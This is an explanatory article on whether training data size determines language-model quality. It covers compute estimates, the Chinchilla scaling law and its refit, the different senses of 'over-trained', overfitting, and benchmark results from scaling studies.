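# Does training data set size determine model quality, and are current large models over-trained?

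## What do data set size, model quality and over-training mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it by running it on an enormous collection of writing, called a data set, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public list of AI models, estimates that language-model data sets grow 3.7-fold each year. The largest models in its list, which runs to August 2025, were trained on tens of trillions of words.

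Training on more text generally makes a model better. It is less clear how much better, or whether developers have passed the point where extra text is worth training on. Critics often call current models "over-trained", but the word has at least three meanings, and evidence that a model is over-trained in one sense may not show that it is over-trained in another.

The answer matters for forecasting who will be able to build capable models. Few organisations can afford the ever-larger amounts of data and computing power that better models may require, but more could build them if much of this is wasted.

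### From text to a working model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are mostly common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The usual rule of thumb for English is three quarters of a word per token, so 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words.

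The model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that the program multiplies and adds together to turn the preceding tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. The data set size, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining.

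Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use for anything else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning one for a new task typically takes minutes to hours. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference.

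### What a training run costs

The cost of pretraining, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), follows from N and D with surprisingly little else. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2N operations. Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. That takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, because the computer must calculate one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and over the whole data set

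C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this rule in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calculates the compute for its models the same way. The factor of 6 is still used, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scaling analysis methods.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 16 trillion tokens, it gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI lists. This match is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because published compute figures often come from the same formula.

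The rule also leaves out the computation that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all these models, use to compare each token with the earlier tokens in its context. This computation grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because they mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, where it was a small fraction of the total. For training on very long documents, 6ND is an underestimate.

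Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, or 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has therefore used as much compute as pretraining did. For Llama 3 8B, that is 45 trillion tokens, which is a lot for a research model but not necessarily for a popular product.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the meaning of N. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Training compute therefore depends on the active parameters, those used for any one token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of training runs, uses the active count in the formula for this reason. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters,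 of which 22 billion are active, and it trained on 36 trillion tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's entry. With the total count, the result would be more than ten times too high. The choice also affects the ratio of tokens to parameters, which for this model is about 1,600 using the active count but only about 150 using the total.

### Two measures of quality

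Researchers who study training usually measure quality as loss, where lower is better. They hold some text back from training, have the model predict it token by token, and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it one in five would have a loss of 1.6. The loss can't reach zero, because no reader could predict ordinary prose perfectly.

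People who use models care instead about benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly or programming problems solved. These scores tend to rise as loss falls. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and found that average error over 17 benchmarks fell predictably as loss fell. From small experiments, they predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model.

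That result, though, is for an average across selected tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept only the benchmarks on which a small model beat guessing by ten percentage points. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 benchmarks from the same study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. A fall in loss is therefore decent evidence that a model has improved in general, but poor evidence of whether it has improved at any particular skill.

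Part of the reason is how multiple-choice tests are scored. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, so it scores a point. If more training raises these to 40% and 45%, the model loses the point even though it now gives the right answer a higher probability.

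*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between loss and performance on other tasks depends mainly on the pretraining data, while model size and even very different architectures make little difference. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different abilities if they were trained on different collections. The choice of held-out text also matters. In the data that Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined, which of two training collections looked better for a question-answering test depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code.

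When the data stay the same, loss is much more reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, even assume that equal loss then means equal capability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs that stretched limited data in several ways all fell on one curve relating loss to benchmark results, which offers some support for that assumption. But these comparisons concern models before post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a pretraining setting that pulls parameters towards zero. In some groups of these models, the one with the lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Claims about finished models therefore need to be tested after post-training.

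### Raw, unique and useful tokens

A figure such as "fifteen trillion tokens" is not quite a precise measure of how much text a model was trained on. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds hundreds of trillions of words of raw text, according to Epoch AI, but this text is full of navigation menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages. Developers remove the clutter and duplicates, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, and filter for quality, which involves judgement and error. For instance, some automatic filters for toxic language also discard legitimate writing in African American English.

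The tokens left after de-duplication are the unique tokens, and each full pass over them in training is an epoch. Four epochs on 4 trillion unique tokens make a data set size of 16 trillion, all of which count towards training compute under the 6ND rule. But the model may gain less from repeated text than from fresh text, so *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports unique and processed tokens separately. Its longest runs had 400 unique tokens and 1,600 processed tokens per parameter. In its fits for a model of 134 million parameters, four epochs on the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 epochs of fresh text.

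Useful tokens are harder to count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that two collections with equal token counts can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty and relevance to the eventual task. Researchers have no direct measure of usefulness, so they can only train models on different collections and see which gives the lower loss or the better scores. The answer may change with the task. For example, a million tokens of tax law are very useful for training a model for accountants, but perhaps useless for training one that writes Python.

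### Three senses of "over-trained"

In the research literature, "over-trained" is usually a neutral technical term. For any fixed amount of training compute, one split between model size and data, called the compute-optimal split, gives the lowest loss. Gadre and colleagues define a model as over-trained if it had more tokens per parameter than that split. The usual rule of thumb puts the optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, and the figure held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-analysed it. Llama 3 8B had 1,875. By that rule, the same compute could have trained a model nearly ten times larger on about a tenth of the text, and reached a lower loss. But the larger model would also cost nearly ten times as much per token to run, which gave Meta a good reason to prefer the smaller one.

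Over-training is wasteful, by contrast, when the developer could have had the same quality for less, and whether that is true depends on which costs are counted. A small model with a very long training run looks extravagant if only training is counted, but may be the cheapest choice once inference is included. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues this for models that attempt each problem many times, where a low cost per attempt matters a lot. A compute-optimal run can also be wasteful. If half its tokens were junk that a better filter would have caught, the developer wasted compute at 20 tokens per parameter, just as they would have at 2,000.

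Over-training is harmful when the finished model is worse than it would have been with less data. This is the strongest and most surprising of the claims, and its best-known statement is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who call the effect catastrophic overtraining. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although the base model had kept improving throughout. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, so a long pretraining run does not by itself prove damage.

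Without a qualifier, "over-trained" means past compute-optimal.

### Why over-training is not overfitting

Overfitting is an older problem that is easy to confuse with over-training. A model overfits when it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This shows up as loss that keeps falling on the training text but begins to rise on held-out text.

A single pass through the data gives a model little chance to do this. As *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch* (2024) explains, every batch in a single pass is text the model has not seen before, so its error on that batch is a fair estimate of its error on new text from the same source. Repeating the data makes overfitting more likely, though apparently not at once. Huang and colleagues saw no overfitting in up to four epochs. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation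 for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a run of 100 epochs on a fortieth of the text that the compute-optimal rule would call for. Held-out loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run, ending well above its level after one epoch.

So a model can be heavily over-trained without overfitting, as long as most of its tokens are fresh. But the model in the 100-epoch experiment overfitted because its text was scarce. Springer and colleagues' base model kept improving, and the harm they report appeared only after fine-tuning, so that harm is not overfitting either.

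Loss on held-out data is a less reliable warning sign in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly on small sets of worked solutions. The model's scores on reasoning tests kept rising until it had memorised the examples almost perfectly, and loss on held-out solutions predicted those scores poorly.

Some older papers use "overtraining" to mean what most researchers now call overfitting. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of how neural networks retain private data, uses it for the point at which held-out loss stops falling. Its experiments also showed that models memorise rare, random sequences long before that point. A model that can recite a passage from its training text has therefore memorised it, but has not necessarily overfitted or been trained for too long.

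## How much does a model improve when it is trained on more data?

More training text almost always lowers a language model's loss, but each extra token helps a little less than the one before. The decline is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. According to the formula, a model of fixed size improves a lot over the first few hundred billion tokens and very little after ten trillion. More text can raise a model's score a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

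### The power law

The pattern is older than large language models. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill tried to improve a grammar checker by training existing algorithms on far more text before designing a new one. The program had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four methods on increasing amounts of text, up to a billion words, and all four were still improving at the end. On "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% with a million words to 90.2% with a billion, which cut the error rate roughly in half.

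Banko and Brill called their curves "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points. That pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same factor, describes similar curves without running into this limit. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) interpreted Banko and Brill's curves as a power law and looked for power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found them in all four, in experiments that would have taken a single graphics processor about 50 years.

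If error is proportional to D^−b, where D is the amount of training data, how much more data helps depends on the exponent b. Earlier theory suggested b would be 0.5 or 1. With 0.5, four times the data halves the error. Hestness and colleagues measured 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4%, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. Changing the network's design moved the whole curve up or down but left the exponent almost the same.

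Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for transformers in 2020. For data sets of up to 23 billion tokens, the loss was close to (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about 6%. Both laws hold only if the model is large enough for its data. Hestness and colleagues chose the best model size for each amount of data, and for word-level language models that size grew roughly as D^0.7. When they kept the size fixed, a speech-recognition model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours.

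### A formula for size and data together

A pure power law has another fault: with enough data, it takes the loss all the way to zero. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the laboratory DeepMind published a formula that avoids this and also accounts for the size of the model. It became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text, because prose is never fully predictable. E depends on the test text and the tokenizer, so it isn't a fixed property of English.

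The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, but more data does not change it. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two terms shrink, and A and B set their starting sizes. Researchers find all five constants by training many models and choosing the values that best fit the models' losses.

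The original values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit by reading 240 training runs off one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed, and their paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding sounds harmless, but at 100 billion tokens it inflates the data term by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version is

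L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these values, doubling the data removes 22% of the data term, and multiplying the data by ten removes 57%.

### Ten times the data for the same model

For a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B, the size term is 482.01 / (8 billion)^0.3478, which is about 482.01 / 2,780 = 0.173. This term stays the same however long the model trains. The other columns are calculated in the same way.

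| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 19 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 2.161 |
| 1.5 trillion | 188 | 0.173 | 0.073 | 2.064 |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |
| 150 trillion | 18,750 | 0.173 | 0.014 | 2.004 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.173 | 0 | 1.990 |

Training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion takes ten times as much compute and lowers the loss by 0.042, or 2%. This raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 12.7% to 13.2%. A developer could get the same improvement by staying at 1.5 trillion tokens and enlarging the model to about 18 billion parameters.

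According to the formula, more data always lowers the loss, but the gains for a model of fixed size soon become small. Once the 8-billion-parameter model has been trained on 15 trillion tokens, unlimited further data could lower its loss by only another 0.032. A model ten times larger would reach a loss of 1.97 after 1.5 trillion tokens, which is lower than the smaller model could reach with any amount of data.

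These figures are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The formula was fitted to training runs of 5 to 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times the longest of them. If the formula keeps the same form at that scale, extrapolating adds little error, because shifting β by its standard error of 0.02 would change the data term by only about 7%. The greater worry is that the form may not hold. The choice of fit also matters. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, the tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by 0.067 instead of 0.042. All of these estimates assume fresh text of constant quality, which is doubtful at 15 trillion tokens.

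### Does the formula hold for over-trained models?

Most of the runs behind scaling laws are fairly close to compute-optimal, whereas the 8-billion-parameter example is far past it. Gadre and colleagues tested whether the same formula still works there. They assumed that α and β are equal, which is roughly what the fits show, and rewrote the formula in terms of training compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M:

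L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are A and B multiplied by a constant. At fixed compute, more tokens per parameter means a smaller model, so the first term in the brackets grows with M while the second shrinks. M does not affect the exponent on C, so if the formula is right, over-trained models should improve with compute at the same rate as compute-optimal ones, but start from a higher loss.

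Gadre and colleagues' small models, which had 11 million to 411 million parameters, behaved this way from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. The researchers then fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of them over-trained, and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That model had 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual optimum, and training it took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss.

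This is good evidence that loss stays predictable well past the compute-optimal point. But Llama 3 8B is about three times further past that point and nearly six times larger than the model in the test. The predictions were also less reliable when the test text differed from the training text. For models trained on one collection of English web pages, the predicted loss on computer code was often far off, although the predictions for German were surprisingly accurate.

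### From lower loss to better scores

Gadre and colleagues fitted a second formula that converts loss into average error on benchmarks:

Error = c − k × e^(−γL)

The constants c, k and γ again come from the data. Because of the exponential, a given fall in loss removes more error when the loss is already low. This partly offsets the diminishing returns in the first formula, so a 0.04 fall in loss late in training may reduce error more than its size suggests. But the error can't fall to zero, because the loss can't fall below E.

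Gadre and colleagues chained the two formulas to predict the over-trained model's average error on 17 benchmarks, and came within 3.6% of the actual value. Their predictions for single benchmarks were much less accurate. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted error on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, was off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training data set. Even to predict the average, they had to include a fairly compute-intensive run in the fit. When they left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error of their best prediction rose from 0.05% to over 10%.

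The conversion from loss to performance can also break down when the design of the model changes. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts from 8 to 256. Adding experts lowered the loss, and scores on HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA rose as it fell. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scores rose at first and then dropped while the loss was still falling. Reinforcement learning raised the maths scores, as did taking the most common of 128 answers from the model, but neither removed the drop. This looks like an exception to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly affects the relation between loss and performance.

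### More text of what kind?

Nakamura and colleagues trained one of their model designs twice, first on 125 billion tokens and then on a trillion. Its dimensions imply about 7 billion parameters, of which roughly 1.5 billion are active.

The longer run nearly doubled the model's score on TriviaQA, from 27.9% to 53.5%, and raised its HellaSwag score from 42.6% to 53.8%. Maths scores improved much less, from 31.8% to 36.3% on GSM8K and from 18.8% to 21.4% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant. On these results alone, one might conclude that extra data teaches a model facts but not reasoning.

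However, the two runs used different mixtures of text. Maths made up about a quarter of the 125 billion tokens in the smaller run. To reach a trillion, the researchers had to use their whole collection, which was mostly web text, and the share of maths fell to about 7%. The total grew eightfold, but the amount of maths text only doubled. Nakamura and colleagues blame the small gain on the shortage of good open maths data. The experiment is better evidence that a model improves at whatever its extra text contains than that reasoning has stopped benefiting from data.

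### Where small models level off

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on between 10 and 320 billion tokens, all from web pages filtered for educational value. They trained a separate model to completion for each amount of data. Some previous studies instead took snapshots from a single long run. This can make the earlier snapshots look worse than they should, because those snapshots miss the final stage of training, when the training program adjusts the parameters in smaller and smaller steps.

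Additional data improved accuracy less beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six common-sense and science tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion. Doubling the data to 160 billion tokens added less than one percentage point. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for longer but had also levelled off by 320 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter.

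The difference between the two sizes was even clearer after post-training. Qi and colleagues trained the models further on maths text, fine-tuned them on worked problems, and chose each model's answer to a maths question by a vote among 16 attempts. Doubling pretraining from 80 billion to 160 billion tokens raised the smaller model's score from 14.1% to 14.2% and the larger model's from 13.2% to 26.4%.

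The loss formula has no threshold at "80 to 160", so it would be a mistake to treat that range as a law. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts that going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.080, and that the next three doublings lower it by 0.062, 0.048 and 0.037. These predicted gains shrink gradually, whereas accuracy in the experiment flattened abruptly. The abrupt flattening may have more to do with the six tests than with how much the model was still learning.

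Results from small models also do not reliably predict how much a large one can still gain. One reason is that a small model levels off because of its limited capacity. The 4-billion-parameter model was benefiting from text that the 1-billion-parameter model could no longer use. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16 trillion tokens, had only about 40 tokens per parameter, well below the range in which Qi and colleagues saw returns fall off. Another reason is that small models score close to random guessing on difficult tests. If a 1-billion-parameter model gains nothing on a hard exam from a hundred billion extra tokens, the text may be useless, or the exam may be too hard for any model of that size to show progress. Even the largest model that Gadre and colleagues trained had just 6.9 billion parameters, and they trained it only to the compute-optimal point.

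### What larger models score

Evidence about larger models comes mostly from comparing those that developers have already released. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them open-weight and already post-trained. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. They treat this as the score a developer can hope to reach with that much compute and good post-training. These are their estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 8B used:

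| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The attainable score followed an S-shaped curve, rising with compute and then flattening. To check that the curve was stable, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to one period's models and tested it on the next period's. It was stable on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models scoring below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, newer models kept scoring above it, so the 54% in the table is probably out of date.

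The study can't show how much of this comes from data, because it sorts models by compute alone. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens or a 91-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion. The loss formula gives these two models quite different losses, but the study treats them as equivalent. It also compares whatever models developers chose to release, and developers with more compute may also have had better data and more skilled staff.

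A second analysis in the same paper sorts models by size and release date instead. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on hard maths rose from an estimated 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Small models have therefore come close to the top in maths, but broad knowledge still seems to need more parameters.

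This differs from the result of Nakamura and colleagues, whose extra tokens helped with trivia far more than with maths. Their model was still at an early stage, with many common facts left to learn, and most of the text they added was general web pages. The 13-billion-parameter models that improved so much at maths benefited from four years of progress in training data and post-training, which a count of pretraining tokens does not capture.

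## How should a fixed training budget be split between data and model size?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Since 2022 the usual estimate of the best split has been about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model trained on more than that is over-trained in the technical sense. This estimate replaced earlier advice to train much larger models on much less text, and it still held after a correction to the statistics behind it. But the best ratio depends on the text, the tokenizer and the model's design, and some experiments on newer data sets have found it to be closer to 10.

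### Finding the best split

The budget fixes the product of model size and data, because C = 6ND. Once a developer has chosen N, the number of tokens has to be C/(6N). Putting that into the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term shrinks, but the data term rises because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

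α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β)

Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, or roughly a third of a percent. It also means training on 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β%. At the optimum, these two changes cancel. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two terms must be nearly equal as well, so limited size and limited text add about the same amount to a compute-optimal model's loss.

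Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, solved this condition for N and D:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

Here a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1 and determine how a developer should divide a growing budget. If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, so a hundredfold budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If α were only half of β, most of any increase should go to the model, so a tenfold budget would call for 4.6 times the parameters and 2.2 times the tokens. A term with a smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so keeping it in balance with the other term takes more compute.

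With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, a is 0.513 and b is 0.487. With ten times the compute, the best model is then 3.3 times larger and is trained on 3.1 times as much text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by only about 6%.

Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For that budget, C/6 is 1.2 × 10²³ and G is 0.1196, so the best model size is 0.1196 × (1.2 × 10²³)^0.5126, or about 81 billion parameters. That leaves enough compute for 1.48 trillion tokens, about 18 per parameter. The table compares this split with others that use the same compute.

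| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |
| 40 billion | 3 trillion | 75 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 1.973 |
| 81 billion | 1.48 trillion | 18 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 1.968 |
| 160 billion | 750 billion | 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 1.973 |
| 800 billion | 150 billion | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.170 | 2.022 |

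The first and last models differ in size by a factor of 100 but have the same predicted loss. The prediction for the last model is probably too optimistic, though. Five of the original training runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were so far above the rest that Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the fit.

Near the optimum, the exact split hardly matters. Halving or doubling the model's size raises the loss by about 0.005, and the optimal split could reach that higher loss with roughly 15% less compute. Missing the optimal size by a factor of ten wastes much more compute. According to the formula, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 645 billion tokens would match the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with less than a fifth of the training compute.

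### Large models on little text

The first widely used advice on the split was very different. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, as compute C increases, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27. As Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 170 times larger but trained on only about six times as much text.

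Developers largely followed this pattern. These were some of the largest dense models when Hoffmann and colleagues published their paper:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
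| MT-NLG 530B | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The largest model was about four times the size of the smallest, but they were all trained on nearly the same amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had argued that, for a fixed budget, it is better to train a large model and stop while it is still improving than to train a small one until it stops improving. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed, but thought developers were stopping far too early.

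### Over 400 training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first estimated the best split by training models of a range of sizes, each for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. It then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a curve through those runs. The best model size and amount of data both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

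In the second, more direct method, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each budget. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were limited by their size and larger ones by too little data. The best model sizes across the nine budgets gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.

For the third, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs and derived the split from it, as above. This gave 0.46 and 0.54.

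All three results contradicted Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. By the first method, a 175-billion-parameter model such as GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as it was, and a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues called the large models of the day "significantly undertrained", meaning that the same compute would have produced a better model if developers had used it to train a smaller model on more text. Today's complaint is the opposite, that large models are over-trained.

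### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test this at full scale, they trained a new model with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but split it differently between model size and data. The three methods had estimated the best size for that budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

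Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It also beat MT-NLG 530B, which was more than seven times its size, on most of the tests they shared. But its HellaSwag score was less than two percentage points higher than Gopher's, and it did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

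The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 (just over 1%) lower than Gopher's. A gain of nearly eight points on an exam is large for such a small change in loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the tokenizer and the mixture of training text, which may account for some of the gain. They found that the new optimiser alone lowered the loss. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale, with none in between.

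The smaller experiments are better evidence for the split. In one, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one at the size they recommended and one at the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The first had a clear advantage. Chinchilla mainly shows that the pattern held at a budget nearly 200 times the largest in the nine-budget experiment.

### Why the two teams disagreed

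Part of the explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data they were studying. They could measure the loss for a small amount of text partway through a long run, but the learning rate was still high at that point.

Short training looked worse than it was because the learning-rate schedule didn't match the length of the run. This made models at small budgets seem to need more data than they did. At large budgets the schedule did match, so the results weren't distorted. The need for data therefore appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it really does, and the need for parameters more quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the problem by matching the schedule to the length of each run.

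Kaplan and colleagues' models were also smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. On a logarithmic chart, the curve of best model size against training budget bends downwards at large budgets, so a straight line fitted to small models gives sizes that are too large. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some of this bend in their data and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

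A third difference is what counts as a parameter. Language models have a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers the rest of the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N. This matters most for small models, where the table can be a large share of the total. It holds about 39% of the parameters in the smallest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models and about 1% in the largest.

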